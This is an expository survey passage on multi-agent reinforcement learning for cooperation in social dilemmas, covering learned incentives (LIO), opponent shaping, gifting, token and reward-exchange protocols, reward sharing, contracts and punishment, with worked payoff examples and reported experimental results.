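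Payments fall even where paying would be profitable. A partner that always cooperates in return for 1.5 is worth 2 per round to the giver, but the giver weighs the whole cost against the benefit of a single small update. In this simple model, payments start to rise again only when p, the recipient's probability of cooperating, drops below 0.2, so the pair would cooperate in about one round in five. They would cooperate more often if the recipient learned faster, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that agents paying out of their own reward must learn their policies quickly enough. With neural networks, the outcome can be worse, because a large weight on the cost can shrink the payments to zero, as described earlier.

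A small weight avoids this, but then most of the reward a recipient gets is not deducted from the giver. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022) object in *D3C*, a paper on reward sharing, that LIO agents create extra reward to give away, with no explanation of its source. The missing source doesn't matter to a designer who trains every agent and uses the payments only as a training signal. If the payments stand for money, however, LIO's results don't show whether the givers could afford them.

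The designers also set by hand a cap on the reward one agent can give another, so they need to know roughly how much reward an agent gives up by cooperating. If the cap is too low, a single giver can never make cooperation worthwhile.

The cap also limits how evenly the agents can share their gains. In two-player Escape Room, where the cap is 2, the agent at the lever ends up with at most −1 + 2 = 1, while its partner keeps at least 8 of the 10 points for leaving.

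### An ordinary learner as the recipient

LIO assumes that an agent adds the incentives it receives from other agents to its environment reward and learns from the sum. This is a strong assumption for software agents, because an agent's reward is a number inside its own training program. Another agent can change that number only if the program's owner allows it, and the owner has little reason to do so unless the incentive is worth something outside the game. Yang and colleagues connect LIO with research on reward tampering, which studies interference with an agent's reward signal. They leave open how to stop an agent from using its incentive function to exploit others.

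Experiments in the LIO paper show that this is a practical concern. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a LIO agent was paired with an ordinary policy-gradient learner that could not give rewards. The ordinary learner came to cooperate while the LIO agent defected, for a joint environment reward close to −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation. Nothing in LIO prevents this, because a LIO agent's own policy learns selfishly and cooperates only if another agent rewards it for doing so.

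In that game, the LIO agent gets 0 and its partner gets −3 before incentives. An incentive of just over 1 keeps the partner cooperating and raises its total to slightly more than the −2 it would have received if both had defected. The partner therefore gains almost nothing from the arrangement, even when the incentive makes up for what it loses by cooperating. If the incentive later drops below 1 and the partner keeps cooperating, it is worse off than under mutual defection.

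Something like this happened in the version of Escape Room with fixed roles. When both players were ordinary learners, the one that could pull the lever learned to stay put and earned 0. With a LIO agent as its partner, it learned to pull the lever, and its average reward fell to between −1 and 0, even counting the incentives it received. The LIO agent earned close to the full 10. The pair earned far more in total, but the agent pulling the lever would have earned more by ignoring the incentives.

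### Exploitation between LIO agents

Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, tested whether LIO agents also exploit each other. The thesis measures exploitation as

e = max(0, G_independent − G_paid)

An agent counts as exploited if its return in a group of ordinary actor-critic learners (G_independent) is higher than its return, including payments, in a group of LIO agents (G_paid).

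This benchmark depends on how well ordinary learners do. In the original two-player Escape Room, two ordinary learners both go to the door and lose 1 each, so an agent that loses 1 by going to the lever without payment does not count as exploited. Chelărescu therefore reduced the reward for leaving from 10 to 1.1, and ordinary learners then learned to stay put and earn 0.

When two LIO agents played this version, one of them collected the whole reward for leaving. The other kept going to the lever after the payments had stopped, and its return was below 0. Chelărescu's explanation is that the giver learns it can stop paying because its partner does not retaliate. Both agents had an incentive function and could pay each other, but this did not protect the one at the lever.

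The game also makes fair incentives difficult. Going to the lever carries a penalty of 1 and opening the door yields a reward of 1.1, so both agents benefit only if the one at the door gives the one at the lever between 1 and 1.1. With the original reward of 10, the range is much wider.

Chelărescu then gave the agents an action for rejecting payments. Rejected payments still reduced the giver's reward but no longer affected the recipient. This ended both exploitation and cooperation, as both agents stayed at the start and earned 0.

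This result is weak evidence of what a recipient able to bargain could achieve. LIO incentives are never negative, so refusing one never increases the recipient's reward in the same episode. Refusing could help only if the giver later offered more, and ordinary reinforcement learning misses such delayed effects, as it also does for give-reward actions. Chelărescu proposes that a recipient should instead learn when to reject incentives by considering how accepting one would change its own policy.

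In the reduced Cleanup, the agent that gave rewards ended up worse off than an ordinary learner. One LIO agent cleaned and finished with a return of about +100, while the other collected apples and finished with about −60. Two ordinary learners got about +5 each. These returns add rewards received and subtract rewards given, so the rewards cancel out in each pair's total. The LIO pair therefore collected about 40 apples, roughly four times the ordinary pair's 10.

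If the harvester ate all 40 apples, it must have given the cleaner about 100 units of reward. With a cap of 2 per step, that is also the most it could give in 50 steps, so it may have been giving the maximum almost all the time. One would expect this from an incentive function in which giving 100 units counts as a loss of 0.01. When the harvester gave less, the cleaner stopped working, and Chelărescu found no stable arrangement that left both better off.

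### Would agents that really pay reach an efficient outcome?

A natural response is to make agents give incentives out of their own reward and let them look further ahead. Yang and colleagues cite an economics paper, *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005), that studies this case with fully rational players. Before they play, the players can make binding promises of payments that depend on what everybody does. All the players know all the payoffs, and making the promises costs nothing. Jackson and Wilkie found that the outcome is still not always efficient.

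A small change to the Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this can happen. Suppose a lone defector gets 0.5 instead of 0, and the other payoffs stay the same. Mutual cooperation still has the highest total, at −2. But a player that defects and gives its partner a reward of just over 1 for cooperating ends up with just under −0.5. Its partner ends up with just over −2, slightly more than the −2 it would get by defecting too.

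Suppose the players' promises lead both to cooperate. Payments between them cannot change their total of −2, so at least one player gets −1 or less. That player can do better by promising to hand back whatever it receives, which cancels its partner's promises, and offering slightly more than 1 if the partner alone cooperates. It then gets almost −0.5, so no pair of fixed promises can keep both players cooperating.

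In the original game, this change of promises would yield just under −1, so neither player could gain from it if both were getting −1. Even when the players understand the game perfectly, whether voluntary payments support full cooperation depends on the payoffs. LIO's proof of mutual cooperation does not conflict with this, because it leaves payments out of the giver's reward.

### Ordinary learners in the reduced Cleanup

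Gemp and colleagues' results also conflict with the claim that LIO outperforms ordinary learning in Cleanup. They trained ordinary actor-critic agents on the reduced version with fixed directions, and these agents reached the highest collective return, although Yang and colleagues had reported that they did not. Gemp and colleagues' own method also came close to the best possible return. They did not run LIO because it needs access to every other agent's policy, which their decentralised code could not easily provide. Instead, they compared their curves with LIO's published curve and concluded that the game does not distinguish their method from LIO.

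The two groups probably disagree because they implemented and tuned the ordinary learners differently. Chelărescu, who worked with the published LIO implementation, also found that ordinary learners did poorly. Yang and colleagues' comparison may therefore hold for their own actor-critic agents without showing that selfish agents in general fail in this game.

Selfish agents should also do fairly well when there are only two of them, because one that cleans the river and then walks to the field can eat a good share of the apples it has made possible. In a group of five, the others would eat most of them. Yang and colleagues' selfish agents did learn to clean, and they lost reward mainly by competing for the apples afterwards. LIO agents did better largely because they divided the labour better, which is as much a coordination problem as a social dilemma.

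Gemp and colleagues' result removes most of the evidence that learned payments are necessary in a game where cooperation takes many steps. It also weakens Yang and colleagues' argument that fixing the agents' direction made the dilemma harder. It does not affect the Prisoner's Dilemma or Escape Room, where the payoffs show that a selfish agent has no reason to cooperate in a single round or to pull the lever.

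### Predicting a partner's next update

LIO's most demanding requirement is that an agent know how its partners learn. Research on opponent shaping, in which agents influence one another through their ordinary moves instead of payments, started from a similar requirement and has gradually dropped it.

A LOLA agent maximises the return it expects after its partner's next update. Write V₁ and V₂ for the expected returns of the agent and its partner, and θ₁ and θ₂ for their policy parameters. Foerster and colleagues assume that the partner takes one ordinary learning step of size η, which gives the agent the update

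δ ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη (∂V₁/∂θ₂)ᵀ (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The first term is the ordinary selfish learning update, with step size δ. In the second term, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much a change in the partner's policy affects the agent's expected return, and the last factor measures how the agent's own policy changes the direction in which the partner learns.

In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, that last factor is zero because the partner's slope for cooperating is −1 whatever move the agent makes. A reward of x for cooperating changes the slope to −1 + x, which is why LIO works there. In the repeated game, the agent can also change the slope by reciprocating. If its probability of cooperating rises by ρ after the partner cooperates, the partner's slope is −1 + 2γρ, as calculated earlier. The second term of LOLA's update therefore increases ρ.

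In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat. If one defected while the other cooperated, they usually swapped moves in the next round. A LOLA agent also earned more than an ordinary learner, so each player had a reason to switch to LOLA.

LOLA initially used the partner's actual parameters, and Foerster and colleagues added a version that infers them from behaviour. Both versions assume that the partner learns in a particular way. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is wrong when the partner is another LOLA agent, and that the partner's true learning rate may differ from the assumed one. According to *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018), LOLA fails in some games because each agent acts on the expectation that the other will adapt to it.

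LIO partly avoids this inconsistency. Because a separate function sets the incentives, a LIO partner's policy does learn by an ordinary update. But neither LIO agent anticipates that the other will also change the incentives it gives.

### Learning how a partner learns

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) treats the partner's learning as part of the game, so the agent no longer needs an assumed learning rule. This learning-aware agent plays a long series of episodes with "naive" learners, which consider only the current episode and update their policies between episodes. The learning-aware agent remembers the whole series, updates its policy only at the end, and maximises its total reward over all the episodes.

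Suppose that defecting in the third episode teaches the partner to defect in the fourth. The immediate gain and the later loss now count toward the same return, so a policy gradient can account for both. The agent doesn't need access to its partner's policy or learning rule, because it experiences their effects directly.

Naive learners usually average over a batch of parallel games before they update. In a batch of 100 games, a single action contributes only about a hundredth of the partner's update, but the new policy then affects all 100 games. Meulemans and colleagues derived a gradient that credits each action with later rewards across the whole batch. MFOS, the earlier method that learns over many training runs, gives too much weight to the current episode and can lose the small signal from the partner's learning. With the corrected gradient, agents learned to cooperate and earned high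 returns in several social dilemmas, including one adapted from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test games.

This approach still assumes that the naive partners keep the same learning algorithm during training. It also divides the population into agents that learn quickly and agents that observe them learning.

### From extortion to cooperation

The best way to treat a naive learner is to extort it, by rewarding it just enough to make cooperation worthwhile and keeping most of the gain. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma always defects against a defector and cooperates 60% of the time with a cooperator. If we ignore delays, its partner gets −2 by defecting and −3 + 2 × 0.6 = −1.8 by cooperating, so the partner learns to cooperate. The extorting agent gets −0.6, which is better than the −1 from mutual cooperation. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, MFOS exploited the selfish learner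 to much the same degree. LIO treats an ordinary learner similarly, but it gives rewards instead of partially cooperating.

Extortion can nevertheless lead to cooperation when both sides attempt it. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) summarise the mechanism, which Meulemans and colleagues identified, in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. An agent that plays with naive learners moves away from permanent defection because extorting them earns more. When two extorting agents meet, each makes cooperation worthwhile for the other, and both come to cooperate more. The population therefore has to include both naive learners and extorting agents.

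Weis and colleagues asked whether something simpler could replace the naive learners. Their agents are recurrent neural networks whose memory covers all the previous rounds of a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Such a network can adapt to its partner during an episode without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning. Each payoff is 2 higher than in the version used throughout, so mutual cooperation earns 1 per round and mutual defection earns 0.

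Each agent played half its training episodes against another learning agent. In the other half, its partner was a fixed strategy with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible result of the previous round. The agents did not know which kind of partner they had. Weis and colleagues tested two training algorithms, an ordinary actor-critic method and a new one in which the network predicts how the game will continue and favours actions with better predicted results. Agents trained with either algorithm learned to cooperate.

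Cooperation collapsed into defection when agents trained only with other learning agents, because they had no variety of partners to adapt to. It also collapsed when agents received a description of each fixed partner and a signal identifying learning ones, because they had no need to work out from play whom they were facing. Both changes removed the pressure to learn in context.

Weis and colleagues also reproduced the steps separately:

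1. An agent trained only against the random fixed strategies learned to identify its partner during an episode and move to the best response.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by exploiting the way it adapted.
3. They then trained two of these extorting agents together, and both became more cooperative, within episodes and over the course of training.

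An agent therefore acts as a naive learner when it adapts within an episode, and it learns to influence other adapting agents through slower updates to its parameters. No agent needs a model of another's learning rule, and all agents can use the same algorithm.

The separate steps worked less reliably with the actor-critic method. An extorting agent trained this way earned about 1.25 per round, compared with about 0.9 for the predictive method, but its behaviour was irregular. When two such agents trained together, they moved towards cooperation at first but in some runs later returned to mutual defection. All of these experiments used the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only two actions and makes a partner's response easy to see. The designers also chose the mixture of partners, and that mixture was essential.

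In principle, learning-aware agents could also learn to give incentives without access to their partners' parameters, because an agent that maximises its reward over many episodes takes the later benefits of an incentive into account. Such an agent would also have good reason to give an ordinary learner as small an incentive as possible.

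## Can agents exchange or share rewards by a fixed rule?

An agent that learns what rewards to give others has to predict how they will respond, and it has reason to give as little as possible. A designer can avoid both problems by fixing the terms of the exchange in advance. The agents then learn only how to behave and perhaps when to give or how much to share.

### Gifting and its budget

In 2020, Andrei Lupu and Doina Precup introduced gifting, the simplest fixed rule for sharing rewards, which lets an agent take an action that gives reward to another. According to Gemp and colleagues, each gift was worth +1, and Lupu and Precup tested gifting on a version of Harvest under three budget rules. Under the zero-sum rule, the giver loses what the recipient gains. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) compares this with a rule that gives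 each agent a fixed budget for gifts in every episode.

Ordinary learners tend to stop making gifts that reduce their own reward, as zero-sum gifts do. A gift from a separate budget doesn't reduce the giver's reward, so learners aren't discouraged from making it, but nothing directs it towards useful behaviour. It also adds new reward to the game.

In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) prove a stronger result for zero-sum gifts in single-round games. Whatever the others do, an agent earns more by taking the same action without the gift. So no agent gives anything in an equilibrium where each player makes a definite choice, and these equilibria are the same as in the game without gifts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only one is still mutual defection. Gifting can help only in games that already have a good equilibrium, by making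 learners more likely to reach it.

Stag Hunt is such a game. In Wang and colleagues' version, both players get 2 if they hunt together, a forager always gets 1, and a lone hunter gets r, which is negative. If r is −6, hunting is better only when the partner hunts more than 7/8 of the time. The table shows how many of 1,024 training runs ended with everyone hunting, with a gift size of 10:

| | Without gifting | With gifting |
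|---|---|---|
| r = −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| r = −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| r = −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| r = −6, three players | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| r = −6, four players | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| r = −6, repeated for ten rounds | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifting helped most where hunting alone was most costly, but even then about four runs in five ended in foraging.

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to lower risk, because a gift makes up for part of what a lone hunter loses. This explanation doesn't fit the one-round game. The players choose at the same time, so an agent can expect the same gift whether it hunts or forages, and the gift cannot make hunting the better choice. The gifts an agent receives also have no effect on its learning in the equations Wang and colleagues used to calculate learning with exact gradients.

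The points an agent gives away do affect what it learns. Suppose r is −6, and each agent hunts without giving with probability 0.4, forages without giving with probability 0.1, hunts and gives with probability 0.25, and forages and gives with probability 0.25. The partner then hunts 65% of the time, so hunting earns −0.8 on average and foraging earns 1. Each gift takes 10 points from the giver, so giving half the time lowers the agent's average reward by 5, to −5.17, not counting gifts it receives. Hunting without a gift beats this average by 4.37, and foraging without a gift beats it by 6.17. But a policy-gradient update also weights each action by how often the agent takes it, so it reinforces hunting by 0.4 × 4.37 = 1.7 and foraging by only 0.1 × 6.17 = 0.6. The agent hunts more, although foraging earns more. Destroying the 10 points would have the same effect as giving them away.

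The agents whose results are in the table learned from sampled rewards, so other effects may have contributed. In the repeated game, a gift can also depend on what the recipient did in the previous round, which makes it a real incentive. Wang and colleagues note that this can create new equilibria, but they describe their results for repeated play as preliminary.

### Tokens of a fixed size

Gifting lets agents decide whether to give. Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), which Thomy Phan and colleagues introduced in 2022, prescribes that as well. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, describe it as a two-phase protocol for exchanging tokens of a fixed size x. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout, an agent's payoffs become:

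| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1 + 2x | −3 + x |
| **Defect** | −x | −2 |

These payoffs would result if an agent that is doing well sends its partner a token worth x, and the partner replies with +x if it is also doing well and −x if it is not. Two cooperators each receive x from the other's token and x from the other's reply. A lone defector sends x to the agent it exploits and gets −x in reply. Two defectors are both doing badly, so neither sends anything.

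Against a cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if −1 + 2x ≥ −x, or x ≥ 1/3. Against a defector, the condition is −3 + x ≥ −2, or x ≥ 1. The token must therefore be at least 1, the value that MATE originally used. At exactly 1, an agent facing a defector gets −2 whether it cooperates or defects, so cooperating is strictly better in that case only with a larger token.

When both agents cooperate, the tokens add to their total reward instead of transferring reward between them. With x = 1, the total rises from −2 to 2. As with LIO's incentives, this is a problem only if the tokens stand for money.

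The token size needed also depends on the scale of the payoffs. If a designer multiplies every payoff by 10, the dilemma stays the same, but the minimum token rises to 10. With a token of 1, cooperating with a defector then yields −29, compared with −20 for defecting.

### Exchanging reward differences

Altmann and colleagues designed Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange (DRIVE) to remove this dependence. At every step, the agents do the following:

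1. Each agent checks whether things are going at least as well as it expected, counting both the reward it has just received and the future rewards it now expects. If so, it sends its latest reward to its neighbours as a request.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own average reward so far and sends back the difference.
3. The agent that sent the request adds the lowest difference it gets back to its own reward. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has calculated from its own.

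Suppose agent 1 defects and gets 0 while agent 2 cooperates and gets −3. Agent 1 sends 0. If agent 2's average is also −3, the difference is −3 − 0 = −3. Agent 1 ends up with 0 − 3 = −3 and agent 2 with −3 + 3 = 0, so they have swapped payoffs. When both cooperate or both defect, the differences are zero in the long run. The payoffs are now:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
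| **Cooperate** | −1 | 0 |
| **Defect** | −3 | −2 |

Cooperating yields a payoff 2 higher than defecting, whatever the partner does. It remains the better choice if every payoff is multiplied by the same positive number or increased by the same amount.

The agents swap payoffs exactly only if agent 2's average payoff equals its current one. If that average is u, the defector ends up with u and the exploited agent with −3 − u. Cooperating is the better choice whatever the other agent does, as long as u is below −1. Suppose two agents cooperate for ten rounds and agent 1 then defects. Including this round, agent 2's average is −13/11, or about −1.18. Agent 1 also gets −1.18, only 0.18 less than if it had cooperated. The penalty grows if agent 1 keeps defecting, because agent 2's average falls. Altmann and colleagues use the average so that DRIVE responds more to systematic exploitation than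 to a single bad outcome.

The swap also assumes that agent 2's reward is lower than it expected, so it sends no request. But after long exploitation, agent 2 may have learned to expect −3. It would then send a request too, and the same difference would count twice, leaving the defector with −6 and the exploited agent with 3. This strengthens the penalty for defecting, but the payoffs no longer swap.

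In larger groups, the penalty comes from the neighbour with the lowest average, so it doesn't shrink as the group grows. The defector loses this amount only once, but every neighbour that answered it can gain, so with more than two agents DRIVE can also create reward.

### Tests under changed rewards

Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE against MATE, LIO, inequity aversion and selfish learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins with two and four agents, and a 12-agent Harvest. They ran each method 20 times, with 4,000 training epochs per run. With unchanged rewards, DRIVE and MATE had the highest rates of cooperation in both versions of Coins and in Harvest, where MATE was slightly ahead.

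They then changed all agents' rewards during training in four ways. The first raised the rewards gradually to five times their original size, and the second shrank them to about 2% of it. The third started them at ten times the original size and raised them in steps to 13 times. The fourth made them swing up and down as they shrank.

| | Cooperation under changed rewards |
|---|---|
| DRIVE | Little affected by the first three changes; dips and recovers when rewards swing close to zero |
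| MATE | Withstands only the gradual increase in Harvest; otherwise deteriorates, sometimes below selfish learners |
| LIO | Robust in four-agent Coins; deteriorates in the other games |
| Inequity aversion | Affected in both versions of Coins, where it never beats selfish learners |

The dips are understandable, because when rewards are close to zero it hardly matters what anyone does.

LIO's cap on incentives probably explains some of its failures. Altmann and colleagues set the cap at 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and did not change it when the payoffs grew. During the gradual increase, the reward an agent gives up by cooperating rises from 1 to 5 and passes the cap halfway through training. In the stepped version, this loss is at least 10 from the start, so no incentive LIO can offer is large enough to offset it. The results show that LIO needs retuning when payoffs change, but not how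 well it would work if the cap changed with the payoffs.

The results for inequity aversion are less informative because Altmann and colleagues used the weights that Hughes and colleagues had chosen for other games, including 0.05 for guilt. As calculated earlier, guilt removes the temptation to defect in this Prisoner's Dilemma only if its weight exceeds 1/3. That threshold is the same at every payoff scale, because the penalty grows in proportion to the payoffs. Inequity aversion therefore fails because the guilt weight is too low, both here and with the original payoffs.

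All four changes applied equally to every agent. A worn sensor that halved only one agent's rewards could cause problems, because DRIVE compares rewards between agents. For example, when the unequal prisoners described earlier both cooperate, one gets −1 and the other −6. If both send requests, DRIVE changes these payoffs to −11 and 4 respectively, because it treats a permanent difference as exploitation. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes agents of the same kind.

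### Who would follow the protocol?

DRIVE relies on agents to report their own rewards. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs Altmann and colleagues use, a lone defector ends up with −3 if it sends its request but keeps its 0 if it sends nothing. Withholding the request therefore gains it 3, and the agent it exploits stays at −3. Altmann and colleagues argue that withholding requests gives an agent no stable advantage because it loses the benefits of the exchange. They accept, however, that no scheme based on self-reported signals can punish an agent that always defects and never sends a request.

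Agents can also gain by lying. If the exploited agent claims an average of −10 instead of −3, it takes another 7 points from the defector. It could take reward from a cooperator in the same way. Altmann and colleagues call false responses a limitation of DRIVE and suggest random audits.

One honest neighbour is enough to impose some penalty on an agent that sends requests, so DRIVE can tolerate some silent agents in a well-connected group. MATE has a similar weakness if its tokens work as described above, because a defector that sends no token avoids the fine. Both methods need someone to ensure that each agent runs the protocol and reports truthfully, which is easy for a designer who controls all the agents but hard when they have separate owners.

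### Sharing rewards instead of exchanging them

Agents can also give one another a permanent share of their rewards. If two agents each pass on a share s, an agent's reward becomes

(1 − s) × own reward + s × partner's reward

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates lowers its own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, so the slope for cooperating is −(1 − s) + 2s = 3s − 1. Agents therefore learn to cooperate once s exceeds 1/3. At s = 1/3, an agent keeps 2/3 of its own reward and receives 1/3 of its partner's, so it values its partner's reward half as much as its own. This matches the earlier result that an intrinsic social reward needs a weight above one half. Unlike the intrinsic reward, this rule is budget-balanced, because each unit that one agent receives comes from the other.

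In D3C, the method of Gemp and colleagues, agents learn the shares. Agent i has a set of weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to 1 and determine how much of its reward goes to each agent j, including itself. It learns from

r̃ᵢ = Σⱼ Aⱼᵢ rⱼ

where rⱼ is agent j's environment reward. Every agent starts by keeping 99% of its own reward. In the reinforcement-learning version, it then makes a small random change to its weights, holds them fixed for a few training updates and checks its return. If the return has fallen, it moves the weights in the opposite direction. If not, it leaves them as they were.

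Gemp and colleagues derive this rule from the price of anarchy, which is the group's total loss in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total loss possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players lose 4 points in total when both defect and 2 when both cooperate, so the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means that selfish behaviour does not add to the group's loss. Calculating the ratio requires knowing the equilibria and the best outcome, which is impractical in most games. D3C agents instead use an upper bound on a local version of the ratio, and each agent can estimate this bound from whether its own loss is rising.

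Gemp and colleagues point out that the ratio is flawed because adding a constant to every loss changes the price but not the equilibria. If each player lost 10 more points in every outcome, the price in the Prisoner's Dilemma would be 24/22, or about 1.09, although the dilemma would be just as hard. The reinforcement-learning version therefore uses the change in loss without dividing it by the size of the loss.

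One test of D3C is a road network in which a new shortcut makes traffic worse. Without the shortcut, four drivers each take 65 minutes. Once it opens, each driver saves time by taking it whatever the others do, so they all take it and their trips last 80 minutes. The price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23. D3C drivers brought the average travel time close to the best possible.

In Coins, D3C agents came close to the returns of agents trained on the group total, although individual runs switched between cooperation and defection. In the five-agent Cleanup, D3C agents earned more than selfish learners, both as a group and individually. They took turns cleaning, and all earned positive returns. When Gemp and colleagues trained agents on the group total, two always cleaned while three ate.

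These agents gain by sharing when the others share too, but a selfish agent might gain more. Gemp and colleagues prove that in one game based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, D3C agents lose less than agents that always defect. That game is unusual because each player also benefits when the others defect against one another, so cooperation between two players harms everyone else. In Cleanup, by contrast, a selfish agent benefits from the cleaning that others do.

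D3C also requires every agent to announce its reward honestly at each step and train on the resulting mixture of rewards. An agent can't refuse what it receives, even if that is a share of another agent's loss. Gemp and colleagues compare this to stealing and suggest that a proper market would need a negotiation stage. They cite a theorem that no mechanism can always be efficient, balance its budget, make participation worthwhile and make the intended behaviour an equilibrium all at once, and of these four properties D3C guarantees only budget balance.

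### The smallest share that removes a dilemma

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, ask how much reward agents need to give away. They define a game's self-interest level as the largest proportion of their own rewards that agents can keep while each agent's best choice, whatever the others do, is still to play its part in the best outcome for the group. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the level is 2/3, so each agent must give away at least 1/3 of its rewards.

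The agents commit to these transfers once, before they play. No agent has to care about the others, predict how they learn or meet them again. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma commit to transferring slightly more than 1/3 of their rewards, each gets −1 instead of −2, so a selfish agent has good reason to join an agreement that binds both.

With more players, Willis and colleagues find that the result depends on who affects whom. Suppose that one agent's cooperation costs it 1 and gives the others a total of 2, divided equally. If each of the N agents gives away a proportion s of its reward, split equally among the others, then cooperating changes an agent's reward after sharing by −(1 − s) + 2s/(N − 1). This is positive when s exceeds (N − 1)/(N + 1), a threshold of 1/3 for two agents, 2/3 for five and about 90% for 20. In a large group, each agent gets back only a small part of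 the benefit it creates, so the agents have to share almost all of their rewards.

If the agents instead form a ring in which each agent's cooperation gives a reward of 2 to the next, the agent that receives it can return 1/3 of its reward to the one that helped it. The required share stays at 1/3 however large the ring is. Willis and colleagues provide an algorithm for finding these targeted arrangements, but it requires the game's payoffs, which are hard to obtain for environments like Cleanup.

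The commitment also needs enforcement, because once its partner has agreed to cooperate, each agent has an incentive to keep its whole reward or report a smaller one. Willis and colleagues do not specify how to enforce it, but they mention reputation and legal contracts. An enforcer would need to know how much every agent earned, though it would not have to judge their behavior.

### Binding contracts

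Contracts can instead attach payments to behaviour. Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell developed formal contracts for reinforcement-learning agents. Willis and colleagues describe these contracts as binding agreements that can include payments. According to *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), MOCA, the learning method from Christoffersen and colleagues' work, allows gifts only to agents that show specified behaviour.

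The two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma could agree that anyone who defects alone will give the other F of their reward. The lone defector then gets −F and the lone cooperator gets −3 + F. Cooperating is better against a cooperator if −1 > −F and against a defector if −3 + F > −2, both of which simplify to F > 1. With such an F, the players cooperate and neither has to give the other anything, whereas an LIO agent may have to keep giving rewards.

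A contract also avoids the problem Jackson and Wilkie found with voluntary promises, because neither player can change the terms alone. In the altered game where a lone defector gets 0.5, a fine above 1.5 is enough to make both cooperate.

But a contract doesn't determine who gets the gains. If one player makes a final offer, it can demand almost 1 point from the other as a condition of signing. The other player would accept because it would still get slightly more than the −2 it gets when both defect. The outcome is efficient, but nearly all the benefit goes to the player that wrote the contract.

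Willis and colleagues object that contracts about actions are burdensome, because the parties have to agree on how much reward to transfer for each combination of actions in every situation. In Cleanup, a contract could reward an agent for each piece of waste it removes, which is easy to count. In Harvest, it would have to define overharvesting, which is harder because whether taking an apple does damage depends on how many other apples remain nearby. Someone would also have to observe the agents' actions and be able to take reward from an agent that breaks the contract.

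## Can agents learn to punish free-riders?

Where nobody can enforce a contract, the agents have to penalise one another. LIO agents cannot do this, because they can only give rewards.

A fine for defecting affects a learner much like a payment for cooperating, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout, either has to exceed 1. But a giver has to pay more than 1 every time its partner cooperates, while a punisher spends only when its partner defects. If imposing a fine costs 0.5 and the partner defects in one round out of 100, the punisher spends an average of 0.005 per round.

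However, the threat has to be credible. When somebody defects, punishing them immediately lowers the punisher's own reward, while the whole group shares the benefit if the defector cooperates later.

### Leaving the punishment to others

A game from *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) gives a numerical example of this problem. Four players each get 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a group project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 tokens while the group receives 1.6 in total. If everyone contributes everything, each player gets 32. If one player keeps all its tokens and the others still contribute everything, it gets 44 and the others get 24 each.

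The players then see what everyone contributed and can pay to punish. Each token spent takes 3 from the target. Since a free-rider gains 12 by not contributing, a contributor that spends 5 tokens to take 15 makes free-riding unprofitable. Suppose one contributor does this, and the free-rider contributes everything in the next round. The totals over the two rounds are:

| | Nobody punishes | One contributor punishes |
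|---|---|---|
| Punisher | 48 | 51 |
| Each other contributor | 48 | 56 |
| Free-rider | 88 | 61 |

The punisher gains 3, but the two contributors that did not punish gain 8 each. Every contributor does better if another one punishes, and if they all wait, nobody does. This is called second-order free-riding, where agents benefit from others' sanctions without giving up any reward to sanction free-riders themselves.

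The example favors the punisher because the free-rider reforms immediately. If one round remains after the punishment, the punisher gains only if the chance of reform is above 5/8. A learning agent changes its policy slightly after each penalty, so the punisher has to keep punishing at a loss for a long time before it benefits. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to miss this delayed benefit, just as it tends to miss the delayed benefit of payments.

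Punishment also lowers the group's total reward at first. Over the two rounds, the four players together end up with 8 fewer tokens than if nobody had punished, and they come out ahead only after another round of full contributions.

### Whom people punish

People often punish anyway. Herrmann and colleagues adapted their game from a 2002 experiment by Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr, the economist behind the inequity-aversion model. That experiment and others showed that many people pay to punish free-riders, and that this can sustain cooperation even when neither reciprocity nor the law gives anyone a reason to cooperate. People punish even in games they play only once, where they cannot benefit if a free-rider reforms. They probably do so because they are angry at unfairness and at being exploited.

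In comparable experiments in the United States and Western Europe, the option to punish had always increased cooperation. Herrmann and colleagues ran the game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and found that this does not hold everywhere. Punishment raised contributions in 11 cities, in some of them only with weak statistical support, and made no significant difference in the other five. These are the average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in four of the cities:

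| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
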